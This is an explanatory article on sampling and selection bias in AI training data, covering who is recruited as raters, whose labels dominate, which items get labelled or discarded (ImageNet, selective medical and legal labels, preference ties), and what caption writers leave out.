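The researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but used their judgement to make the final choice. They included the fourth part because they could not legally hire people by demographic criteria but wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups.

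A candidate who disagreed with the researchers on a third of the sensitive passages would fall below the agreement threshold, whether through inattention or a different idea of what is sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training the model partly towards their own preferences, but they attribute this to writing the instructions and answering raters' questions about difficult cases.

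The researchers also tested whether the model pleased only the raters they had picked. A second group of raters from the same suppliers, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. These raters agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened raters, so screening had not produced an unusually like-minded team. In another experiment, the researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the excluded group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4 per cent they achieved for the raters whose data they were trained on.

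This is fairly good evidence that the test itself did little to change the overall verdict. It is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because everyone in both experiments had already signed up with the same two suppliers. Preferring InstructGPT to GPT-3 was also an easy choice, and raters who agree on it could easily disagree about a political question or a joke.

Only 19 of the raters, around half the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent (four people) each. All 19 were glad to have done the work, but any unhappy raters may be among those who did not reply.

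Older datasets rarely give even this much detail. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which gave detailed information about their raters. Eckman and colleagues praised the InstructGPT paper in 2024 for its openness, and in a May 2026 course Eckman and colleagues were still urging machine-learning researchers to publish how they select raters. The public learned about the daily routine of OpenAI's Project Lily from Cox's reporting.

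Routine quality checks also affect who stays in a sample. Posch and colleagues requested the same number of responses from every country, in English, and used four attention checks to catch random clicking and poor English. The checks removed between 14 and 20 per cent of American responses, depending on the year, and between 47 and 55 per cent of Indonesian ones. Equal groups of 1,800 shrank to 1,497 Americans and 877 Indonesians. The checks may have improved the data, but a labelling project that used them would end up with far more American judgements than Indonesian ones, even if it had requested equal numbers.

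### Who stays and supplies most of the labels

A person who labels 1,000 posts influences a dataset a hundred times as much as someone who labels ten. The list of raters can therefore look balanced even when a few of them produced most of the labels.

For *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) asked people to judge Icelandic blog comments for 25 qualities, including toxicity, sarcasm and sympathy. The 170 raters gave an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5. The less active half therefore supplied at most about 12 per cent of the 19,301 labels.

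Suppose that 17 of the 170 raters produce half the labels and mark 40 per cent of comments as toxic, while everyone else marks 20 per cent. The average rater would call 22 per cent of comments toxic, but 30 per cent of the recorded labels would be "toxic". The covariance formula gives the same 8-point bias if the number of labels per rater replaces the inclusion probability. If activity were unrelated to strictness, the concentration of labels among a few raters would make the result less precise but would not bias it.

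The study's recruitment method makes such a link plausible. The researchers found most participants through Facebook groups, with an appeal to help fight hate speech and toxic behaviour. Participants were unpaid, though one chosen at random received a prize. People who care strongly about toxic comments had the most reason to join and continue, and they may also be quicker to see toxicity. The researchers did not test this, but they warn of possible bias in the tasks with few labels.

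Participation fell for tasks later in the list, which Friðriksdóttir and colleagues attribute to fatigue or to raters' priorities. Raters labelled 981 comments for toxicity and 877 for hate speech, but only 342 for contempt. Across the tasks, a comment received 1.3 labels on average, so the recorded answer was often one person's opinion. The researchers suggest showing each person the tasks in a random order, which would spread the labels more evenly but would not stop the keenest raters from providing most of them.

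Ratings in paid projects can be just as concentrated among a few people. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, which would be more than 800 per rater if the 40 raters split them equally. Usually only one person judged each comparison, to limit costs. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with raters who worked full-time.

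On the big platforms, people in poorer countries tend to work longer hours. Posch and colleagues found that Venezuela, the Philippines and Indonesia had the highest shares of workers who spent more than 20 hours a week on CrowdFlower, while many workers in richer countries spent less than two. Counting workers by nationality would therefore understate how much of the work came from poorer countries. Less experienced workers can also be undercounted. In the 2026 comparison of a survey sample with Prolific's active pool, workers with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in the sample in all three countries, though most demographic differences were modest.

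There is less direct evidence on which raters employers keep. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. If managers drop workers who exceed the estimate, they will keep faster workers and lose some careful ones, but the survey did not follow people who had lost their jobs.

### Whether a rater's identity changes the labels

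Pei and Jurgens built the POPQUORN dataset to measure how much labels vary with a rater's background. It contains 45,000 labels from 1,484 Prolific workers chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people rated how offensive they found 1,500 Reddit comments, from 1 to 5.

Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher for offensiveness than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly. On a reading test with largely factual answers, people with graduate degrees did somewhat better than those who had only finished high school. Differences in skill and schooling could explain the test results, whereas the offensiveness ratings may reflect real differences of opinion.

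The group differences in offensiveness ratings are less certain than they look. Each person rated about 50 comments, so one unusually strict person produces about 50 high scores. Pei and Jurgens describe an adjustment for differences between comments but none for differences between individual raters. Without one, the analysis treats 13,036 ratings from 262 people as if they were nearly independent.

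White raters' average scores correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original raters were probably White, but the gap could also come from the number of ratings averaged. A sample that mirrors the US population would supply roughly six White ratings per comment and one Black rating, and an average of six is much steadier than a single score. Given how weakly individual raters agreed, this difference alone could reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.4.

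Group differences also appear in labels from CrowdFlower. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) examined Wikipedia comments, each rated by about ten people, and compared groups of raters on comments that both groups had rated.

| Raters | Share of comments marked toxic |
|---|---|
| Women / men | 16.4% / 12.1% |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 15.1% / 12.5% |
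| Native / non-native English speakers | 16.9% / 11.8% |

Language may explain part of the gap between women and men, because women were the majority on CrowdFlower only in the United States and the Philippines. Gender still had a significant effect on the toxicity labels when Liu and colleagues analysed the traits together. Non-native speakers may have missed some insults, so their lower figure may partly reflect error rather than a different standard.

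These rates show roughly how much recruitment can matter. If men supply 65 per cent of the labels instead of half, the share of toxic comments falls from 14.2 to 13.6 per cent, which is hardly noticeable. If non-native speakers supply 80 per cent of the labels for a website whose readers are all native speakers, the share falls from 16.9 to 12.8 per cent, and the developer misses about a quarter of what the readers would call toxic.

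Raters' beliefs may affect their ratings more than their race does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people. Black raters gave these an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White raters 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Ratings were much more strongly correlated with scores on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.51), and people who scored higher on the scale tended to find the posts less offensive. The belief scale accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation between raters' average scores, and race for about 1 per cent.

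The comparison somewhat overstates the belief scale's link with the ratings. The scale includes questions about whether racial inequality exists, and one of the posts plays down anti-Black racism, so the scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion. People also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, and may have tried to be consistent. But the link with racist beliefs also appeared in a second study of 571 posts and 173 raters, which did adjust for differences between individuals. In that study, race was not among the significant associations for the anti-Black posts.

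### Why group differences predict individuals poorly

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, seem to contradict the studies that found group differences. They added components representing raters' sociodemographic groups to models that predict how each rater will label toxic content, but the predictions did not improve significantly. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average must explain the behaviour of its members.

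Both results can be right because predicting one rater's score is different from estimating a group's average. In Sap and colleagues' study, the averages for Black and White raters differed by 0.30 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would find the anti-Black posts more offensive than a randomly chosen White rater about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. Race is therefore a poor guide to one person's answer. In a large dataset, however, individual differences average out while the group difference remains, and replacing all the White raters with Black raters would raise the average score by about a quarter of a point.

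The models in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments were also built to capture individual behaviour. Once a model has learned from someone's labels that they are a strict rater, adding their age or gender improves its predictions little. Demographic groups may therefore still differ in their average ratings even if adding demographic data doesn't improve such a model.

Differences between groups of raters can also cancel out across a dataset. Sap and colleagues found that conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. In a dataset with both kinds of post, conservatives and liberals could flag the same number of posts but disagree about which ones. A study that averages over all the posts would then find little difference between the groups, even if a study of one kind of post would find a large difference.

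Inaccurate personal details could also hide some differences between groups of raters. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that some crowdworkers give false demographic answers to protect their privacy, which makes the groups look more alike.

Developers can set hiring quotas for age, sex and race, which will help where those traits affect the average rating, as language seems to have done for the Wikipedia comments. Quotas can't guarantee a balance of beliefs, though. Sap and colleagues recruited for racial and political diversity and still got 59 per cent liberals and 29 per cent conservatives. Reweighting the labels has the same limit, because it can only adjust for traits that were recorded.

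## Which items raters include, skip or discard

A balanced team of raters can still produce a skewed dataset if the items that get labels differ from the items that don't. This happens when raters reject or skip items, when experts choose which cases to investigate, and when developers discard answers on which raters disagreed.

### How raters chose ImageNet's pictures

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, and for about a decade it was the main test of image-recognition software. Its creators searched sites such as Flickr for pictures of each object, then asked MTurk workers to pick out the ones that showed it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) later repeated this task and describe it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates and a definition of the object, with instructions to accept objects that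 were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter but to avoid drawings and paintings.

An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. If eight out of ten workers select a photograph from the "throne" grid, its selection frequency is 0.8. ImageNet's creators kept the images that a clear majority selected, so an image's chance of being included depended heavily on how readily people recognised the object. A worker might not select an image because they overlooked it, were unsure or thought it showed a stool, and the grid doesn't record which.

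Recht and colleagues tested whether models trained on the original ImageNet would do equally well on new pictures gathered in the same way. They collected Flickr images from a similar period, had at least ten workers judge each one, and built three test sets of 10,000 images each, known as ImageNet-V2. They also reviewed the sets themselves and removed mislabeled pictures.

| How the researchers chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
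|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected for each object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images changed the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding the early design AlexNet and models built to match it.

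The matched set in the first row should have been no harder than the original images, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71 when the same workers judged them. Yet the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 per cent on the original images to 72.2 per cent on the matched set. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and the better ones lost slightly less accuracy, which would be unexpected if developers had merely tuned them to the old test.

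### Why matching the frequencies failed

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. They compare the problem to matching a pile of coins rigged to land heads with a pile of fair coins. If someone flips each coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time. Those coins have the same results as the rigged ones, but another ten flips would show the difference.

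Most of the new Flickr images came from an unfiltered pool and were poor examples of the object, so an image that eight out of ten workers selected was more likely to be a mediocre one whose score was too high by chance than an excellent one whose score was too low. The original ImageNet images had already been through one round of selection, so the same score was more trustworthy for them.

In a simplified version of their statistical model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new test set becomes a blend of images with the intended selection frequencies and images with the frequencies of the unfiltered pool. With n workers per image, the intended share is

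n / (n + α + β)

where α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread across the pool. If both are 2, as in the researchers' illustration, ten workers per image give a set that is 71 per cent as intended and 29 per cent unfiltered. Forty workers would raise the intended share to 91 per cent. The original data fit this account, because when the researchers repeated the matching with only five workers' answers per image, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

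They also paid 40 new workers to judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the replication's images. Both figures are well above those of Recht and colleagues, possibly because the second study paid more and hired only workers with good records. But the replication's images also went from 2 points ahead of the originals to 4.5 points behind.

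Giving more weight to the new images that workers selected often made the two sets match on the fresh measurements and cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. With forty answers per image, those measurements still contain some noise, and this biases the result. A standard correction, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one answer at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller statistical model reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or a little over two-thirds.

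Some of the remainder may have a similar cause. The statistical model does not account for some workers selecting more freely than others. Also, two groups of workers had approved the original images, several years apart, while only one group had approved the new ones.

### What later checks of ImageNet found

Selection frequency measures how often raters accept a label, not whether it is the best one. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), raters judged several possible labels for each image. For more than 70 per cent of the images, they accepted another label at least half as often as the official one. A photograph of a desk can show a keyboard, a mouse and a mobile phone, and a rater asked only whether it contains a mouse will correctly say yes.

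In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue that images with more than one valid label explain much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. They found more than one valid label in about 48 per cent of the matched ImageNet-V2 images, compared with 16 per cent of the original ImageNet images. When they accepted any valid label as correct, the accuracy gap across 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points. On a stricter measure of how many of an image's labels a model finds, the gap was 0–6 points.

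The difference between 48 and 16 per cent is probably exaggerated, because different teams relabelled the two sets under different rules. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, in which 34.4 and 30.0 per cent had multiple labels. The 6-point gap on Anzaku and colleagues' stricter measure also can't be subtracted from the 14-point gap in ordinary accuracy, because the scales differ. Their explanation may also overlap with Engstrom and colleagues' if workers select an object less often when the picture contains other objects.

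A recent check also found many plain errors in the original test images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven raters to relabel all 50,000. They judged about 12 per cent of the old labels wrong, including those on the 3.8 per cent of images that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object. A third of the images had more than one valid label. The team traced one photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that it showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake. More raters without specialist knowledge would probably not have caught that mistake.

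Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2 have wrong labels, despite the earlier clean-up. They counted how often the official label differed when two AI models agreed on an image. Some of those labels are probably incomplete rather than wrong, because ImageNet-V2 lists only one object per picture and both models may have named another. The new raters also had limitations, since none was a wildlife expert, all had a European background, and they could see suggestions from AI models as they worked.

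### When an expert's decision creates the label

Much medical and legal data comes from people who were doing another job, unlike ImageNet's workers, who knew they were building a dataset. A blood test result can serve as a label, but only if a doctor ordered the test. When a judge refuses bail, no one learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. Researchers call these selective labels, because an expert's decision determines whether the outcome is recorded.

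Suppose 1,000 patients have identical medical records and 100 of them have a serious infection, so the true risk is 10 per cent. Their doctor notices that some look ill in ways the records don't mention, and tests 80 of the infected patients and 220 of the others. Every result is accurate. A model trained only on the tested patients will estimate the risk of infection at 80 in 300, or 27 per cent. If the developer instead includes the untested patients and assumes they are healthy, the estimate will be 80 in 1,000, or 8 per cent.

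The first developer's error follows the odds rule for missing labels, since infected patients were about 3.3 times as likely to get a test. The second developer replaced missing labels with labels that are sometimes false, which can make groups with the same infection rate appear to differ. If doctors tested only 60 of the 100 infected patients in another group of 1,000, the second developer's model would put that group's risk at 6 per cent instead of 10.

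Developers of medical models often label untested patients as negative, according to *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024). *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a negative label may then mean only that no one tested the patient. Chang and colleagues measured how much testing differed by race in the emergency departments of two American teaching hospitals. They paired visits by Black and White patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score.

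At the Boston hospital, which supplied 94,320 of the paired visits, White patients were slightly more likely than Black patients to have a complete blood count (63.0 per cent compared with 61.3) and a blood culture, which detects infection in the blood (10.3 compared with 9.5). Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage (19.3 per cent compared with 17.2). The Michigan hospital's results were similar. Before the pairing, the Boston gap in blood counts was 9.1 points, so most of it reflected differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency.

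The remaining gaps are small, but a model could still learn them. If blood cultures came back positive equally often in both groups, the Boston records would show roughly 8 per cent fewer infections per visit for Black patients, only because they had fewer tests. The researchers measured testing but not its effect on a trained model. Measuring that effect would require knowing who was really ill. The records also cannot show whether doctors had good reasons for the differences.

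One alternative is to treat people without a diagnosis as unlabelled. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* does this with health records, on the grounds that people with a diagnosis are a biased sample of everyone with the disease. Some doctors mistake early symptoms for normal ageing or fail to follow up complaints from patients in underrepresented groups, and some patients can't afford to see a doctor. The method plausibly assumes that people with Alzheimer's whose records look more like those of healthy people are less likely to have been diagnosed, but the records alone can't confirm this.

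Disagreement among experts can also help researchers deal with selective labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), along with a related paper from the same year, with formalising the problem and proposing a better way to evaluate models despite it, which focuses on cases where human decisions differ. For example, if a lenient judge releases the kind of defendant whom a strict judge would detain, researchers can learn from the lenient judge's cases how such defendants behave on bail.

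This doesn't help with defendants whom every judge detains, so De-Arteaga and colleagues designed a method for such cases. Where experts nearly always make the same decision, they assume that the experts are right and use the decision as the missing label. They tried this on the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. They trained a model to predict whether call workers would order an investigation. If the predicted chance was below 5 per cent, they added the case to the training data as if the child was known not to have later gone into care.

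In the test with partly artificial outcomes, the added cases corrected the model's errors on confidently dismissed reports. But the researchers had constructed those outcomes so that every confident dismissal was correct. The test therefore couldn't show what happens when experts share a prejudice, which the method would copy into the labels. The researchers left that question for later work.

Selective labels still make it hard to compare AI with human decision-makers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and demonstrated on criminal-justice data. As in the hotline study, the difficulty is that the data come from the decisions the AI is supposed to improve.

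### Skipping an item or answering "don't know"

Most labelling tasks require an answer, so a rater who doesn't know has to guess. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it encourages satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Others think that forcing people to give opinions they don't hold produces worse data.

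Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) that gave half the raters a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3 per cent chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. They also describe work by Bassignana and Plank (2022), whose raters marked relationships between people, places and other things mentioned in texts, and could flag a label as uncertain. Raters used the flag more often in some kinds of text, and the trained model also did worse on those.

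Eckman and colleagues cautiously conclude that such options provide useful information and don't encourage laziness. The first experiment is reassuring about the average, but a small number of skipped items can still matter if they have something in common. Suppose raters skipped 3 per cent of 10,000 posts, and all 300 were in a dialect with only 500 posts. They would have left 60 per cent of that dialect's posts unlabelled, but the overall distribution of labels might barely change. The uncertain flags show that raters' doubts can cluster in this way.

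A recorded "don't know" is also more useful than a forced guess or a silent skip, because a developer can see how much the results depend on it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which checked labels in image benchmarks, let a rater answer "correct", "wrong" or "unclear". The researchers calculated a lower bound on the share of wrong labels by counting every unclear answer as correct, and an upper bound by counting every unclear answer as wrong.

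### The case for and against dropping disputed items

Developers often discard items on which raters disagree, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. Engstrom and colleagues say that images that few workers select are likely to be confusing or mislabelled. Some of the images that none of their 36 workers selected appear to be mislabelled. A model trained on such images learns the mistake, and dropping them is much cheaper than paying an expert to examine each one.

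Pictures that people agree on tend to look alike. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) built an alternative to ImageNet from LAION, a collection of 400 million web images with captions. They chose pictures by caption alone, so a picture's appearance could affect its selection only through its caption. The new dataset has 822,000 images covering 915 of ImageNet's categories. In almost two-thirds of these categories, the new images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on the new images.

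Shirali and Hardt also found that the version of ImageNet-V2 with an average selection frequency of 0.73 was about as varied as their caption-based set, while the version with an average of 0.93 was more uniform and closer to the original ImageNet. Raters who can see a picture apparently prefer typical examples, such as a throne seen from the front in a palace, and requiring near-unanimity strengthens the effect of that preference.

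Raters didn't check the labels in the caption-based set, so some of the lost accuracy could come from captions that mention an object the picture doesn't show. CLIP, an AI model, had also removed images that matched their captions poorly before the researchers began. But CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only 2 points, so the new pictures can't be much harder in general.

When labels record opinions, dropping disputed items can erase a minority's view, just as keeping only the majority label does. Suppose a fifth of raters find a phrase offensive and the rest don't. Five randomly chosen raters judge each post that contains it, and the developer keeps only the posts on which at least four agree. About 74 per cent of the posts stay in the dataset as harmless, fewer than 1 per cent stay as offensive, and 26 per cent drop out. Almost all the remaining posts are labelled harmless, so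 a model trained on them learns that the phrase offends nobody.

Some disputed items can be kept if raters review them again. Volkov and colleagues report an earlier case study in which trained raters reviewed difficult images where their labels conflicted with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In about half the cases, the raters accepted the model's label or added it to their own, and in the other half their original label had been right. Deleting all these images would have discarded about as many good human labels as doubtful ones.

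Recht and colleagues and Shirali and Hardt varied only the test images, using models already trained on the original ImageNet, so their results don't prove that models learn better when developers keep disputed items. A direct test would be to train one model on items with high agreement and another on an equally large set that includes disputed ones, then compare them on items with expert-checked labels. Whether keeping disputed items helps probably depends on why raters disagreed, since a model can learn a lot from an unusual view of a throne but little from a mislabelled snake.

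### Ties between two answers

In preference data, the equivalent of a disputed item is a pair of replies that a rater considers equally good. Developers can record a tie, force the rater to choose, or drop the comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual formula for turning choices into scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

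probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the basic formula has no separate outcome for a tie.

Dropping ties can make a mild preference look strong. Suppose 100 raters compare a formal reply with a chatty one. Thirty prefer the formal reply, 10 prefer the chatty one and 60 see no difference. If the developer drops the ties, the formal reply wins 30 of 40 comparisons, or 75 per cent, and the formula gives it a score 1.10 higher than the chatty one. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each reply, the formal reply wins 60 per cent and its score is only 0.41 higher.

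Forcing a choice gives the same 60 per cent on average if raters who see no difference choose at random. If they settle ties by habit, such as picking the longer reply, the habit will appear in the data as a preference. The case for dropping ties is that some raters may use them to avoid reading carefully, and a careless tie would make two unequal replies look equally good.

### When an algorithm chooses what raters see

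Raters don't always see a random selection of items. In active learning, an algorithm picks the items whose labels should improve the model most, often those where the model's predictions are least certain. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF, developers often collect preference data this way too.

This kind of selection has an advantage over selection by raters, because the developer knows the rule. If the rule uses only features available to the model, the main risk is misleading test scores. But if the model is confidently wrong about some kind of post, an algorithm that selects only posts the model is uncertain about may never send that kind to a rater. The developer would then have no labels for those posts, just as there is no record of how defendants whom every judge detains would have behaved if released.

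Choosing the items that a model gets wrong causes a different problem, because a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. If 120 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, and a model disagrees with a tenth of the correct labels and half of the wrong ones, it will appear to fail on 148 images, of which 60 (41 per cent) are mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found a similar share in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that are difficult for models. About 36 per cent of its images had wrong labels, or 44 per cent after a correction for errors that the rater had missed. Half of that estimate rests on Volkov and colleagues' new labels and the rest on a single volunteer's answers, so the exact figure is uncertain.

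The algorithm also decides the order in which raters see the items. Eckman and colleagues point out that active learning selects items to improve the model without considering how one item affects a rater's judgement of the next. For example, a very hateful post may make the following one seem mild. Random order would spread such effects evenly, but an algorithm can't randomise the order if it picks each item according to what the model has just learned.

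## What raters leave out when they describe images and events

People seldom state the obvious in captions or other writing, so books and web pages have the same gaps as the text raters produce for AI training.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured reporting bias in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to only 1.9 million, so software that judged how common events are by counting mentions would rank murder above breathing. People also wrote "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time", and mentioned someone's head 400 times as often as someone's spleen.

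People also write more about dramatic events. In 2006 the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes.

Whether people mention a detail depends on how much it matters as well as how rare it is. They write "brown hair" more often than "red hair", because hair colour helps describe someone even when it is common. They rarely mention a scratch on someone's arm, however unusual, because it seldom matters. Gordon and Van Durme also expect omissions to vary with the kind of writing, so a model trained on encyclopedias would have different gaps from one trained on novels.

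### How Grice's maxims predict the gaps

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of this habit in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He proposed that people in conversation expect one another to follow four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

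Stating the obvious can mislead listeners because they expect speakers to follow the maxims. Someone who hears about "the man with two legs" will wonder why the legs matter, and may guess that another man in the story has only one leg.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses the maxims to predict four kinds of information that people will leave out of captions.

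The first thing raters leave out is exact counts. To write "six cats", a rater has to count the cats in the picture, but the phrase tells most readers little more than "a group of cats", and few want the number. A rater who follows Grice's maxims of quantity (say no more than is needed) and relation (be relevant) would therefore choose the vaguer phrase.

Raters also tend to leave out the positions of objects. "A cat left of a dog" gives more detail than "a cat and a dog" and suggests that the arrangement matters. It is also ambiguous, since "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. When people do mention a position, they usually describe where the smaller object is relative to the larger one. They might write "a poster above a bed", but hardly ever "a bed under a poster".

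Raters mention what is absent from an image even less often. Many things are absent from a photograph of a cat and a dog, and a caption that mentioned there were no parrots would imply that someone had expected them.

People also leave out what happened before or after the picture was taken. If a boy is throwing a ball, they don't mention that it will come down, because that is obvious. Whether his friend will catch it is less obvious, but the caption writer has no evidence either way, so guessing would go against the maxim of quality.

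All four predictions depend on what the reader wants to know. Someone captioning a photograph for a prospective tenant might well mention that the kitchen has no oven. Raters who caption random photographs for unknown readers don't know what those readers want, so they name the main objects. But the maxims are flexible enough to explain almost any omission after the fact, so the predictions need to be checked against real captions.

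### Objects that people see but don't mention

An early study, *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015), compared MS COCO's captions with its separate labels for the objects visible in each picture. Of the 73 kinds of object compared, raters mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. Many of the unmentioned objects were small. Raters also left out typical properties. For example, they would mention that a scooter was yellow but not that bananas were.

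A developer who uses captions as labels turns these omissions into errors. If nobody mentions a bicycle in the background, the picture gets the label "no bicycle", and the classifier learns to predict what people would mention instead of what is there. Misra and colleagues therefore split the prediction into two parts, visibility and relevance:

P(mentioned) = P(visible) × P(mentioned if visible) + P(not visible) × P(mentioned if not visible)

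If a bicycle is visible with probability 0.9 and people mention half of visible bicycles, the probability that it is both visible and mentioned is 0.45. The model can then match the captions without treating the bicycle as probably absent.

The method raised the model's score for detecting the 73 kinds of object from 63.7 to 66.8 out of 100. A model trained on the full object labels scored 76.3, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap. Captions alone can't show whether an object is rarely visible or often ignored, so the researchers first trained the model to assume that people mention what is visible, then let it depart from that assumption later in training.

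### Whether language models fill the gaps

Language models learn from much more text than any one person reads, so they might infer facts that people seldom state. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested this possibility with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. BERT's top completion for "The person is ..." was "killed". The models estimated the frequency of some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, more accurately than raw word counts did. But they overestimated very rare events so much that they were less accurate than the counts overall.

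Colour is a convenient test because people know the right answers but seldom write them down. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears about four times as often as "yellow banana". For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with language models' predictions. On average, the predictions correlated at about 0.4 with the human ratings and 0.63 with the word counts.

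Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. After a little extra training on the colour ratings, its predictions for new objects correlated at 0.64 with the human answers, compared with about 0.55 for the text-only models. The researchers concluded that learning from text alone inherently limits a model.

Results from larger models soon weakened that conclusion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the colour test with GPT-3 and PaLM, whose largest versions had 175 billion and 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They looked especially at objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, because people have least reason to mention that colour. Choosing the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in books gives the right answer 44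 per cent of the time, and RoBERTa did no better. After seeing five example questions with answers, the largest GPT-3 was right 82 per cent of the time and the largest PaLM 81 per cent. Without examples, they scored 71 and 53 per cent.

Only one of PaLM's ten remaining errors (red picnic baskets) was clearly a mistake. The experiment doesn't show how the larger models learned the colours. They may have learned them from the few places where someone states the obvious, or from clues in longer passages. People also reveal obvious facts indirectly. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person normally has two legs.

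Language models can still fail to use unstated facts they have learned. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 language models everyday problems that depended on an obvious but unstated requirement and contained distracting details, such as numbers. The models often overlooked the requirement, but in many cases they could supply the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it separately. In those cases, more text stating the obvious might not help much.

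### How often captions count, locate or negate

Kamath and colleagues exclude colour because a model can learn it from scattered examples. Black shoes and a black horse share a visible property, so examples of one help a model recognise black in the other. But a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam, so a model would need many more examples to learn what "before" means in a picture.

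To test their four predictions, the researchers searched the captions and other training text behind three families of image models. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, learned from a version of LAION, the collection of web captions described earlier, that has about two billion captions. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers also searched MS COCO. Their keywords were "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for positions, the numbers from two to ten for counts, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time.

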